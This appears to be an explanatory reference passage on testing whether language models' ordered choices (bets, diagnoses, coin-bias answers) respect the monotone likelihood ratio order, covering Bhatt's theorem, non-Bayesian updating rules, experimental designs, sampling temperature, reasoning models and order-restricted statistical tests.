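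Pooling can also cause a failure. Suppose that a model plays safe half the time, betting low whatever the evidence. The other half of the time it never bets low. It declines 80 per cent of the time and bets high 20 per cent of the time when the urn is low, and does the reverse when the urn is high. Each half could come from a Bayesian with suitable payoffs, and each passes the weak test. When the halves are pooled, the shares for betting low, declining and betting high are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 with the low urn and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 with the high urn, so the odds of declining against betting low fall from 0.8 to 0.2. The theorem assumes that the chooser has the same payoffs throughout, so it doesn't apply to a language model whose sampled answers vary between a cautious attitude and a bold one.

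The chooser may also understand the experiment differently from the experimenter. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, argue that laboratory data always test a theory of updating together with the subjects' conjectures about the design. They prove that without restrictions on those conjectures, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating. With two states, for example, some posteriors need only lie above the prior and others below. Suppose someone starts at 50 per cent for the high urn, moves to 90 per cent after a red ball and to 45 per cent after a blue one. Given the real urns, a Bayesian would move to 67 and 36 per cent. But the person could be a Bayesian who believes that red balls make up 20 per cent of the high urn and about 2 per cent of the low one. Shmaya and Yariv find that standard updating has testable implications when the protocol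 restricts what subjects can plausibly conjecture, for instance by generating the information during the experiment.

Distrust is a more specific conjecture. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, model a chooser who hears how the evidence arises but doubts the account. Where a trusting Bayesian would use the stated probability p(x|s) of signal x in state s, this one uses

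τ p(x|s) + (1 − τ) ρ(x|s)

where τ is the degree of trust and ρ is an alternative account. Such a chooser grows more suspicious after a signal that the stated account makes improbable. Noor and Yang give the example of an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, which is so unlikely that it suggests a scam.

This kind of suspicion can reverse the order of choices. In the two-draw example, suppose the chooser trusts the reports with probability τ = 0.7 and gives the remaining 0.3 to a trickster, who reports two red balls whenever the urn is low and one whenever it is high. The chooser's probability for the high urn is then 0.68 after one red ball but only 0.41 after two, because two red balls are what the trickster would report from a low urn. Under the original stakes, where a high bet needs a probability above two thirds, the chooser bets high after one red ball and declines after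 two.

If all the reports are in fact honest, high bets make up 0.42 of choices with the low urn and 0.48 with the high urn, while refusals rise from 0.09 to 0.36. The odds of a high bet against a refusal therefore fall from 4.7 to 1.3. The data fail the test even though the evidence is in MLR order, the payoffs satisfy single crossing and the chooser follows Bayes' rule, because Bhatt also requires the chooser to know the true information structure, and this one does not. A language model that suspects a prompt is a trick or a test is in a similar position.

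### Passing without Bayes' rule

Many rules other than Bayes' rule also produce ordered choices. A common way to describe such rules is a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980, which puts an exponent on each part of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^β × (likelihood ratio)^α

Bayes' rule is the case where both exponents are 1. As *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) explains, a chooser with α below 1 under-reacts to the evidence and one with α above 1 over-reacts, while β below 1 means neglect of the prior. Taking logarithms turns the exponents into multipliers:

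log posterior odds = β × log prior odds + α × log likelihood ratio

The last term is the *weight of evidence*, the change in log odds that the evidence produces. Researchers can estimate α and β by regression if they have people's stated beliefs. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024), for example, reports estimates of 2.196 for α and 0.681 for β from an experiment with people. With that α, evidence that should double the odds multiplies them by about 4.6.

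Without stated beliefs, the exponents can disappear from view. Suppose that the prior is even and that a chooser has an α of 0.3, so that all evidence counts for 30 per cent of its proper weight. The chooser bets on the high urn once its belief reaches 0.70. The odds at 0.70 are 7 to 3, and the likelihood ratio has to satisfy

(likelihood ratio)^0.3 ≥ 7/3

Raising both sides to the power 1/0.3 gives a likelihood ratio of at least 16.85. A Bayesian with an even prior who sees a likelihood ratio of 16.85 has a belief of about 0.944. The under-reacting chooser therefore makes exactly the same choices as a Bayesian who bets only at that belief or above. A run of red balls from the original urns, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, illustrates this:

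| Red balls in a row | Likelihood ratio | Bayesian's belief | Under-reactor's belief | Both choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.55 | Do not bet |
| 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Do not bet |
| 3 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.65 | Do not bet |
| 4 | 16 | 0.941 | 0.697 | Do not bet |
| 5 | 32 | 0.97 | 0.74 | Bet |

An observer who sees only bets cannot distinguish a chooser who barely responds to evidence from one who updates correctly but is very cautious. To tell them apart, the observer would need to know the stakes or ask the choosers for their beliefs.

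The equivalence also holds with more than two states or actions. Raising every probability to the same positive power keeps the evidence in MLR order, because both sides of the MLR inequality are raised to that power. A Grether chooser therefore acts like a Bayesian who has a different prior and exaggerated or muted evidence that is still in MLR order. By Athey's result, higher signals lead to higher actions, and because the true signals are in MLR order, the choices are too. Every Grether chooser with a positive α and (strict) single crossing payoffs therefore passes the test.

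Rules outside Grether's family can also pass the test. One is *affine distortion*, in which the chooser's belief is a weighted average of the Bayesian posterior and a fixed reference belief. If the weights are equal and the reference belief is 0.5, a stated belief of 0.70 corresponds to a Bayesian posterior of 0.90. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) considers both kinds of rule when it links MLR-ordered signals to beliefs that move in a consistent direction, so economists who need only the direction of an effect don't have to assume that people follow Bayes' rule.

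Some language models can follow these rules on request. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether to convict, based on evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prompts specified an updating rule, such as Bayes' rule, affine distortion or Grether's formula. Large models could approximate each rule, while small models often struggled. A model that faithfully followed an instruction to use an α of 0.3 would pass the MLR test, even though it would be non-Bayesian by design.

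### Counting instead of weighing

A chooser can pass without having anything like a probability. In the urn task, a program could count how many times the word "red" appears in the prompt, then bet low at zero, decline at one and bet high at two. It would make the same choices as the Bayesian in the first example, because the number of red balls drawn is all that can be learned about the urn from the draws.

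One might expect such a program to fail when some evidence deserves more weight than the rest. Suppose that three witnesses each say whether the urn is high or low. The first is right 90 per cent of the time, the other two are each right 55 per cent, and their errors are independent. The program bets low if no witness says "high", declines to bet if one does, and bets high if two or three do. When the two less reliable witnesses say "high" and the most reliable one says "low", the program bets high, although the probability that the urn is high is only 0.14.

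| | Low bet | No bet | High bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low urn | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| High urn | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

The data pass the test comfortably. The odds of declining rather than betting low rise from 1.7 to 11.4, and the odds of betting high rather than declining rise from 0.5 to 3.2. This is expected, because when witnesses are independent given the state, and each is more likely to say "high" when the urn is high, the number who say "high" is always in MLR order, however much their reliability differs.

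Bhatt's construction would explain the program's choices as those of a Bayesian who learns only *how many* witnesses said "high", and they are reasonable given that information. The MLR test therefore cannot distinguish a chooser who misuses good evidence from one who makes good use of poorer evidence. An experimenter who suspects that the program is only counting witnesses has to look at its responses to individual signals, such as when the two poor witnesses contradict the good one.

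### The missing prior

Because the MLR inequality does not contain the prior, the test cannot detect *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something was to begin with. *DIAG* (2026), which uses language models' mistakes to generate new training problems, includes a typical case. Machine A makes 60 per cent of a factory's items and machine B makes 40 per cent. Five per cent of A's items are defective and 3 per cent of B's. A model was asked for the probability that a defective item came from A. The correct answer is 5/7, but the model answered 5/8, which takes only the defect rates into account. The follow-up problem exposes the mistake by cutting A's share to 1 per cent. The correct probability falls to 1.66 per cent, but the same shortcut still gives 62.5 per cent.

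A chooser that takes this shortcut after inspecting one item names A as the more likely machine if the item is defective and B if it is sound. It therefore names A for 5 per cent of A's items and 3 per cent of B's. With B as the low state and A as the high one, the data are in strict MLR order, and they are the same whether A makes 60 per cent of the items or 1 per cent.

A Bayesian who cares equally about both kinds of mistake always names A when A makes 60 per cent of the items, because even a sound item is then more likely to come from A. When A makes 1 per cent, the Bayesian always names B. These choices do not vary with the state, so they satisfy only the weak form of the test. An experimenter who looked for strict ordering would prefer the chooser who ignores the prior.

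Comparing the two factories can expose the neglect if the stakes stay the same. As in the earlier two-action case, let L be the loss from wrongly naming A and G the gain from correctly naming it. A Bayesian would make the shortcut's choices in the first factory only if L/G were between 1.5 and 2.5, and in the second only if it were between about 0.010 and 0.017. These ranges don't overlap, so no Bayesian with the same payoffs in both factories would choose this way. This argument assumes that changing the prior doesn't change the payoffs. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) similarly assumes that new information changes only beliefs, in order to separate them from tastes.

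An even prior has log odds of zero, so Grether's β, the weight on the prior, has no effect on any belief or choice, and an error in it cannot be detected. With an uneven prior, even stated beliefs may not show which weight is wrong. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) points out that moving too little from the prior, a pattern known as conservatism, could come from too much weight on the prior or too little on the evidence. An experimenter has to vary the prior and the evidence separately to find out.

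### Choices that ignore the evidence

A model passes the weak MLR test if its answers have the same distribution in every state. So a model that always declines passes, as does one that picks answers at random with the same probabilities in every state. The factory example shows that a Bayesian may have good reason to give the same answer every time if the evidence is too weak to change the best action. But passing in this way doesn't indicate that a model has responded to the evidence.

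Requiring strict inequalities excludes these cases, but a model whose odds rise by a hundredth of a per cent would still pass. It is more informative to report how much the odds change. For a higher action a′ and a higher state s′, the *odds ratio* is

q(a′|s′) q(a|s) / (q(a′|s) q(a|s′))

The odds ratio equals 1 if the state does not affect the choice between the two actions. For high bets against low bets in the two-draw example, it is (0.36 × 0.49) / (0.09 × 0.16) = 12.25.

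An experimenter who knows the information structure can calculate the largest odds ratio the signals allow. An action's probability under the high urn divided by its probability under the low urn is an average of the likelihood ratios of the signals that lead to it. With two draws, those likelihood ratios run from 0.327 to 4, so no odds ratio can exceed 4/0.327, which is again 12.25. The original chooser reaches this maximum because it bets high only on the strongest evidence for the high urn and low only on the strongest evidence against it. A true odds ratio above the maximum would mean that the chooser had learned about the urn in some other way, perhaps from a careless difference in the wording of the prompts.

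A low odds ratio is harder to interpret, because a model could produce one by ignoring the evidence nine times out of ten and using it perfectly on the tenth, or by always using the evidence but adding a lot of random variation. The odds ratio also does not measure α, since the under-reacting chooser and the cautious Bayesian make identical choices and therefore have the same odds ratio.

### Which of two choosers knows more?

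Bhatt shows that when two choosers both pass, an observer can sometimes rank them by how well informed they are. The ranking builds on older ways of comparing evidence. Under the order that the statistician David Blackwell introduced in the 1950s, one source of evidence is better than another if it gives at least as high an expected payoff in every decision problem. Few pairs of sources meet this standard. Erich Lehmann proposed a more lenient order in 1988. As *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) explains, the Lehmann order applies to MLR-ordered evidence and can rank more pairs because it considers only monotone problems, in which higher actions are more valuable in higher states. Lehmann's own formulation concerned losses relative to a correct action, and *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) distinguishes it from the single crossing version that economists now use.

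Bhatt applies the Lehmann order to choices. If two sets of choice data are in MLR order and the first is higher in the Lehmann order, Bhatt calls the first chooser *revealed more informed*. Suppose that two language models face the same urn task:

| | Low bet | No bet | High bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D, low urn | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model D, high urn | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Model E, low urn | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
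| Model E, high urn | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

To compare them, we take a point in Model E's list of actions and, for each state, find the point in Model D's list with the same share of choices below it. We start with the boundary between low bets and refusals. With the low urn, 50 per cent of Model E's choices lie below this boundary, and the lowest 50 per cent of Model D's choices end among the low bets. With the high urn, 20 per cent of Model E's choices lie below it, and the lowest 20 per cent of Model D's choices end among the refusals. The matching point moves up with the state, as the Lehmann order requires. The same happens at the boundary between refusals and high bets, so Model D ranks above Model E.

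With only two states, the Lehmann and Blackwell orders agree. Model E bets high in 20 per cent of rounds with the low urn and 50 per cent with the high urn. Someone who saw only Model D's answers could bet high whenever Model D did, and also in a random third of the rounds where it refused. That person would also bet high in 20 per cent of rounds with the low urn, but in 70 per cent with the high urn. Model D's answers are therefore better advice than Model E's for anyone with single crossing payoffs.

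If both models received the same draws and no other information about the urn, the gap also shows that Model E cannot be a Bayesian who used all the evidence in the prompt. A Bayesian with single crossing payoffs sets cut-offs on the ordered signals. It therefore bets high as often as possible when the urn is high, given how often it bets high when the urn is low. Model D reached 70 per cent, so that rate was possible, but Model E reached only 50. Model E may have misread some of the draws, or read them correctly and used them inconsistently.

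Bhatt goes further and infers that *any* chooser of the theorem's kind who fits the higher data has better information than any who fits the lower data. This is too strong, because the proof compares only the choosers constructed from the data, with one signal per action. Suppose two Bayesians see the same two draws. The first makes all three choices, as in the original example. The second has payoffs that never make refusal worthwhile, and bets high after two red balls and low otherwise. We can reproduce the second's answers by treating the first's refusals as low bets, but we can't recover the refusals from the second's answers. The first therefore ranks higher, although both saw the same balls. A model that rarely declines can look less informed because it sorts its evidence into fewer groups.

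A higher-ranked model does not necessarily make better decisions. Suppose that one model always identifies the urn correctly but never bets low, so it declines when the urn is low and bets high when it is high. A second model always bets, and picks the right urn 90 per cent of the time. The first model ranks higher because its answers always reveal which urn is in play. But if the urns are equally likely, then under the original stakes, where a correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 2, the first model earns an average of 0.5 per round and the second earns 0.7.

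## How would the test be run on a language model?

An experimenter can run the test on a language model in two ways. In the *drawn-state design*, the experimenter picks a hidden state at random, generates evidence from it with known probabilities, puts the evidence in a prompt and records the model's action. In the *fixed-level design*, the experimenter writes each level of evidence into its own prompt and samples the model's answer to each prompt many times. The fixed-level design is simpler to run and shows more closely how the model treats each piece of evidence, but Bhatt's theorem is about data from the drawn-state design and applies only loosely to the fixed-level design.

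### Drawing a hidden state

Suppose an experimenter has three coins that land heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The experimenter picks one uniformly at random, tosses it five times, shows the model the results and asks whether the coin's bias is low, middle or high. The coin's bias is the state and the tosses are the signal. The likelihood ratio of a higher bias to a lower one rises with the number of heads, so the evidence is in MLR order.

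Suppose also that the model answers "low" after 0 or 1 heads, "middle" after 2 or 3, and "high" after 4 or 5. The binomial formula gives the share of each answer:

| Chance of heads | Low | Middle | High | Odds, middle to low | Odds, high to middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 3.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 14.33 | 1.20 |

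Both columns of odds rise with the bias, so the data pass the test. A Bayesian who names the most probable coin would give the same answers, though the choice after two heads is close, with a probability of 0.415 for the middle coin and 0.410 for the low coin.

Scoring one point for naming the right coin does not satisfy single crossing. Changing the answer from "low" to "middle" changes the score by −1 with the low coin, 1 with the middle coin and 0 with the high coin, but under single crossing a positive gain cannot fall back to zero. This doesn't matter if the model always picks the best answer, because the most probable coin never moves down as the number of heads goes up. It can matter if the model sometimes picks worse answers. Subtracting a point for each step between the answer and the right coin satisfies single crossing, and in this example a Bayesian would give the same answers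 under either scoring rule.

The experimenter can build the table without drawing any coins, because five tosses can come out in only 32 ways and the prompt for a given sequence is the same whichever coin produced it. They measure the model's answers to each of the 32 sequences and weight them by the probability of that sequence under each coin. This gives the same table as an endless run of random draws would.

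### Fixing the evidence in the prompt

In a fixed-level version of the same experiment, the prompts report from 0 to 5 heads, and the experimenter samples a few hundred answers for each number. Here the level of evidence serves as the state, since the experimenter knows it and varies it. The experimenter then checks whether the odds of a higher answer against a lower one ever fall as the number of heads increases.

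To apply the theorem here, the signal would have to be an impression of the text that varies from one sample to the next. The people in the ball-counting task had such impressions, because their errors came from imperfect looking. But a language model that answers without writing out any reasoning computes the same token probabilities every time it gets the same prompt, apart from small numerical differences. Only the draw of a token is random. If such a model always chose the best action, it would give the same answer every time at each level.

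Bhatt's chooser takes only optimal actions. By that standard, a model that responds to one fixed text with "low" 60 per cent of the time, "middle" 30 per cent and "high" 10 per cent must value all three answers equally. One half of the theorem still applies. If the data pass the test, a Bayesian with noisy impressions of the text could have produced them. The other half, that such a Bayesian must pass, does not apply to a model whose randomness comes from sampling tokens, so we need a different condition for that case.

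### A model that sometimes picks worse actions

A common description of an imperfect chooser is the *softmax* or logit rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to

exp(λ × expected payoff)

Here λ ≥ 0 measures how closely choices follow payoffs. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, applies this rule to language models and proves that the chooser picks at random when λ = 0 and approaches always picking the best action as λ grows without limit. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so λ is meaningful only once the units of payoff are fixed.

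The following condition is this reference's own derivation and does not come from Bhatt or Helzner. Write V(a, l) for the expected payoff of action a at evidence level l. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels everything except

log odds of a′ against a = λ × [V(a′, l) − V(a, l)]

The MLR order requires these log odds not to fall as the level rises. For any positive λ, a softmax chooser therefore passes the fixed-level test if and only if the advantage of every higher action over every lower one never falls as the evidence gets stronger. Economists call this property *increasing differences*, and it is stronger than single crossing, which restricts only the sign of the advantage.

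For example, suppose a drug does some harm to a healthy person, a lot of good in a mild infection and a little good in a severe one. If three levels of evidence make these conditions practically certain, respectively, the advantage of the drug over rest might be −1, 3 and 1, which crosses zero once. But with λ = 1, the odds of choosing the drug are 0.37, 20.1 and 2.7, so they fall between the second level and the third. Changing λ does not remove the fall, since it multiplies all three log odds by the same number. A chooser who always took the better option would choose rest, the drug and the drug, and so pass the test.

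With only two states the condition is easier to meet. The expected advantage of a′ over a is then a straight-line function of the probability of the high state, and it slopes upwards if a′ gains more than a does from the state being high. The urn bets have this property under their original stakes. With λ = 1 and a Bayesian's beliefs, they give:

| Red balls in two draws | Probability of the high urn | Odds, declining to betting low | Odds, betting high to declining |
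|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.82 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4.06 | 1.49 |

A softmax chooser with these stakes passes if the probability it assigns to the high urn never falls as the evidence level rises. Its beliefs need not follow Bayes' rule, so a pass here shows only that no step up in the evidence lowered that probability.

The same condition helps in the drawn-state design. Let c(a|x) be the share of action a after signal x. Multiplying out the MLR inequality and pairing up the terms gives

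q(a′|s′) q(a|s) − q(a′|s) q(a|s′) = Σ [p(x′|s′) p(x|s) − p(x′|s) p(x|s′)] × [c(a′|x′) c(a|x) − c(a′|x) c(a|x′)]

where the sum runs over every pair of signals with x′ above x. The first bracket is never negative if the evidence is in MLR order. The second is never negative if the model's responses to the signals are in MLR order, which is what the fixed-level test checks. So if the evidence is ordered and the model passes at every level, the data from drawn states must pass as well. A softmax chooser that updates by Bayes' rule does so if its payoffs have increasing differences in the state, because higher signals then raise the average advantage of higher actions.

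Giving one point for a right answer is a risky way to score the coin task, because a softmax model that has identified the coin with certainty can still fail the test. With the high coin, "low" and "middle" both score zero, so the model picks them equally often. With the middle coin, it picks "middle" more often than "low". The odds of "middle" against "low" therefore fall from the middle coin to the high one, and the model fails. With only five tosses, the problem may not appear. At λ = 5, for example, the odds rise from 0.41 for the low coin to 0.93 for the middle coin and 1.77 for the high coin. Scoring answers by their distance from the right one removes this problem at any strength of evidence.

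### Where the two designs disagree

A model can pass with drawn states and still fail at fixed levels, because each row of drawn-state data averages over many pieces of evidence. Suppose that a model handles the coin task as before, except that it answers "middle" after five heads, perhaps because it treats a perfect run as a sign of a trick. Across the three coins, the odds of "high" against "middle" still rise, from 0.06 to 0.24 to 0.59, and so do the odds of "middle" against "low", from 0.84 to 3.5 to 19.8. Four heads are common enough with the high coin to mask the "middle" answers after five.

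The fixed-level design reveals the error because the answer drops from "high" to "middle" when the evidence rises from four heads to five. Experimenters should therefore look at the individual levels to check whether a model handles evidence in the right order, and combine the levels into a row for each state to apply Bhatt's theorem. If they have the model's answers to every possible signal, they can use the same answers for both.

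### Choosing the actions

The answers need an order that comes from their payoffs, and there should be at least three of them, since with two the test reduces to first-order dominance. Bets, doses and degrees of urgency all work. One task in *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses four grades of medical urgency, from routine to emergency. Refusal is harder to place in the order. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) first asked models whether they felt able to make a diagnosis, and then which diagnosis they would make if they had to. This gives three actions, with deferring naturally between "condition absent" and "condition present". Asking both questions also shows which way a model leans when it defers, which a single question with three options would not show.

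Another option is to ask the model for a probability and sort the replies into bands, but models tend to give round and extreme numbers. Extreme answers are a problem because a model that starts at 100 per cent cannot raise its estimate when given evidence in favour. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared asking for one estimate with asking for five weighted estimates, in 15 set-ups of recent models. Asking for five reduced the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale in every set-up, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points.

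Models also tend to favour options by their position in the list. Samanta and colleagues address this by repeating each question with the options rotated, so that every option appears once in every position. A position bias does not affect the MLR test if it adds the same constant to the log odds of "high" against "middle" at every level of evidence, because the comparison between levels then stays the same. This requires the experimenter to keep the options in one order throughout or test each order separately. Pooling the answers from different orders can make the test fail even when every order passes on its own. Averaging the log probabilities instead of the shares avoids this, because each option's total then contains each position's constant exactly once.

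Some replies will fit none of the options. The experimenter can safely discard them after adding up the answers for each state or level, because this multiplies all the remaining shares in a row by the same number and leaves the odds between them unchanged. First-order dominance does not have this advantage, since removing one kind of answer changes the chance that an answer is above a cut-off.

### Choosing the evidence

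Coins and urns are artificial, but their likelihood ratios are known exactly. Samanta and colleagues use coins with a bias of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 and up to 100 tosses. This is close to the drawn-state design, except that they ask models to predict the next toss instead of offering an ordered set of bets. With more natural evidence, the experimenter often has only a rating. Jhang took everyday statements from a dataset in which people marked whether a new sentence made a hypothesis more or less likely, but not by how much. These labels rank sentences that support the hypothesis above those that weaken it, but they don't rank two supporting sentences against each other, so they cannot supply three or more graded levels. And if raters put two levels in the wrong order, a model that ordered them correctly would fail the test.

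The wording has to stay the same at every level of evidence strength. Jhang presented the same sentence as something "you learned" and as something "someone said". The "you learned" version moved the models' probabilities further in 13 of the 15 set-ups, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. A sentence typically shifted the probabilities by 16 to 29 points, so the difference is not negligible. If an experimenter wrote the weak evidence as hearsay and the strong evidence as fact, a model could pass the test by responding to the phrasing.

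Results can depend even more on whether the prompt lists the tosses or just counts them. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) either a record of coin tosses or a summary of the same tosses. They then measured how closely the models' stated estimates followed the share of heads, with a slope of 1 for following it exactly and 0 for no response. After a record of 64 tosses, the slopes in the three smallest models were 0.02, 0.20 and 0.32. Given the counts for the same tosses, two of these models had slopes of 0.5 to 1.0 and the third had a slope of 0.31. But when Llama-3.1-8B was asked to continue the record, the slope for its probability of heads as the next token was 0.74. An experimenter who gave this model a record could therefore conclude that it ignores evidence if they asked for an estimate, but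 that it responds strongly if they asked it to continue the sequence.

The order of the tosses should not matter to a Bayesian who knows that they are independent. Three heads in five tosses can occur in ten orders, and using only one order for each number of heads could confuse the effect of the count with the effect of, say, ending on a head. It is better to use all the orders, or a random selection, and to do the same with paraphrases of the question. The way the tosses are presented also matters. Samanta and colleagues found that small models could behave visibly differently when they received the tosses one message at a time rather than all in one prompt, though the gap shrank in larger models.

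### Temperature and token probabilities

Most models have a sampling setting called *temperature*. A temperature of T raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T, so lower temperatures make the most likely answer more dominant. At T = 0.5, the odds of declining against betting low in the urn table become 0.61, 3.3 and 16.4, the squares of the earlier figures, and they still rise. The temperature therefore cannot change the true result of a fixed-level test when each answer is a single token and the model does not reason first. It can change the result with drawn states, because that test averages over evidence after the odds have been raised to a power.

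*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that when preferences are estimated from a logit model, varying the temperature only rescales the quantity behind the choices and adds no information about preferences. The study keeps the temperature at 1. Helzner's λ describes the model as sampled, so it can change with temperature. In an illustration, Helzner had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each sort insurance claims and bet on urns, and found a structured effect of temperature on λ in two of the four combinations of model and task. The data were inconclusive for the other two. At very low temperatures, nearly all the answers at a level are the same, so many shares are zero and few odds can be compared.

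Some providers no longer allow the choice. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores the temperature and two related settings.

For a model that does not reason, token probabilities are better than sampled answers when they are available. One query gives the whole distribution over the options, including options too rare to turn up in a hundred samples. The experimenter should check that the options together account for a reasonable share of the total probability, since the model may be about to write something else. Li and colleagues used a minimum of 0.3.

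Token probabilities are mostly unavailable for the strongest models. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message that they "are not supported with reasoning models", although one user still obtained some from GPT-5.1. Without them, the experimenter has to sample answers and count them, which introduces sampling error and means deciding how many answers are enough.

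### Models that reason before they answer

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, randomness comes from the reasoning as well as the last token. Two samples from the same prompt may count the heads differently or apply different rules to the same count. Temperature affects every step, so the argument about raising odds to a power no longer applies to the final answer.

On the other hand, the fixed-level design now fits the theorem better, because the reasoning supplies a signal that varies between samples. Li and colleagues found that the slope of Qwen3-8B's estimate on the record rose from 0.20 to 0.96 after the model counted the heads in writing. When the written count was wrong, the answer followed it. The count is then a noisy signal of the level, as the theorem requires. The experimenter can see this signal, and so could check directly whether the counts are in MLR order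 by level and whether the answers rise with the counts. Small counting errors would usually preserve the order, but occasional wild guesses would not.

Reasoning cannot be turned off in the leading models. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that both models always reason and that they reject attempts to write the start of the answer for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max", with no option to turn reasoning off. Such a model may well calculate the posterior exactly and give the same answer every time at each level. The fixed-level test then checks only whether the answer ever falls from one level to the next. The drawn-state design is still informative because the tosses supply the variation.

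### Has anyone run it?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the MLR test to a language model, but several studies have run other tests from the same family. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) uses the most similar data, since its analyst sees only the states and the model's actions. It tests whether some payoffs would make the model a Bayesian maximiser with limited attention, and estimates those payoffs, but doesn't order the states or actions. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash choose from 8,807 menus of Apple Watches, to test whether their choices could come from a random mixture of fixed rankings. DeepSeek's choices were closer to fitting such a mixture. In that test, the menu changes and the models receive no evidence. *A Survey of Reinforcement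 Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results of this sort depend on the prompt, the subject and the version of the model, so they describe a particular trained system rather than a stable set of preferences. This would also apply to the results of an MLR test.

The most similar study is by Yamin and colleagues. They gave GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout four medical diagnosis tasks of 200 cases each. In separate conversations, they asked for the probability that the patient had the condition and for a decision. They then sorted the cases into five groups by stated probability and tested whether the decisions shifted consistently from one group to the next. In 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions shifted strictly in one direction. In six, the results were compatible with no change between at least one pair of neighbouring groups.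 In one, Llama on childhood fever, the decisions shifted in the wrong direction.

This test orders the cases by the belief the model states, whereas the MLR test orders them by the true state or the evidence. It is also much more lenient, because it requires only that *some* scoring of the three actions makes the average score rise from group to group, and the scores do not have to follow an order fixed in advance. With two groups, any change in the shares would pass. With five groups the requirement is harder to meet, but it still does not compare the odds of each pair of actions. Yamin and colleagues chose the weaker condition so that it would hold for a broad class of imperfect choosers that includes softmax as a special case. In these tasks the patient either has the condition or does not, so a softmax chooser guided by its stated probability would also pass the MLR test, with the actions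 ranked by how much they gain when the condition is present. Running the MLR test on the same decisions would show whether softmax describes the models or whether the broader class is needed to describe them.

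## How can the ordering be checked from a finite number of answers?

Bhatt's theorem assumes the exact share of each action is known, but an experimenter has only counts, which vary by chance. Suppose a model ignores the state and picks each of three actions with equal probability, which satisfies the weak form of the MLR order. In a sample of its answers from two states, the observed odds will be in order only about one time in six, because chance is equally likely to produce any ranking of the three actions by how much their shares grew from one state to the other. The experimenter therefore has to test whether the counts are further out of order than chance would explain.

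### A table of odds ratios

The counts go into a table with the states as rows and the actions as columns, both ordered from low to high. Each block of two neighbouring rows and two neighbouring columns has an odds ratio, so a table with three states and four actions has six. *A Unified Approach to Likelihood Inference on Stochastic Orderings* (Dardanoni and Forcina, 1998) uses the fact that, when no cell has probability zero, the MLR order holds if and only if every odds ratio is at least 1.

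Model B from the first section, which satisfies dominance but not the MLR order, is a useful case. Suppose it gives 100 answers per urn and the counts happen to match its true shares:

| | Low bet | No bet | High bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low urn | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| High urn | 40 | 20 | 40 |

The odds ratios are (50 × 20) / (30 × 40) = 0.83 and (30 × 40) / (20 × 20) = 3.0, and the violation is the 0.83. To see how much chance could contribute, we take logarithms, because the standard error of a log odds ratio is roughly the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. The log of 0.83 is −0.18, and its standard error is

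√(1/50 + 1/30 + 1/40 + 1/20) = 0.36

A model whose true odds were the same with both urns would show a fall at least this large in about 30 per cent of experiments. One hundred answers per urn are therefore far too few to show that Model B's true odds fall.

### Comparing two fits

A table usually has several odds ratios, which are not independent, so testing them one at a time is awkward. *Order-restricted inference* tests them together by fitting the table twice. The unrestricted fit uses the observed shares, and the restricted fit uses the shares in MLR order that make the counts most probable. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log likelihoods. It is zero if the observed table is already in order, and it grows with the size of the violation.

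For Model B, the restricted fit moves a few answers between low bets and refusals until the odds between them are equal in the two rows, and leaves the high bets alone:

| | Low bet | No bet | High bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low urn, fitted | 51.4 | 28.6 | 20 |
| High urn, fitted | 38.6 | 21.4 | 40 |

The fitted counts are so close to the observed ones that the statistic is only 0.26.

The usual chi-squared cut-offs do not apply. With a single inequality and exactly equal true odds, the estimate falls on the permitted side half the time, and the statistic is then zero. The other half of the time, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the overall 5 per cent cut-off is 2.71 instead of 3.84. With more inequalities, the statistic follows a mixture of chi-squared distributions, known as *chi-bar-squared*, whose weights depend on the unknown true shares.

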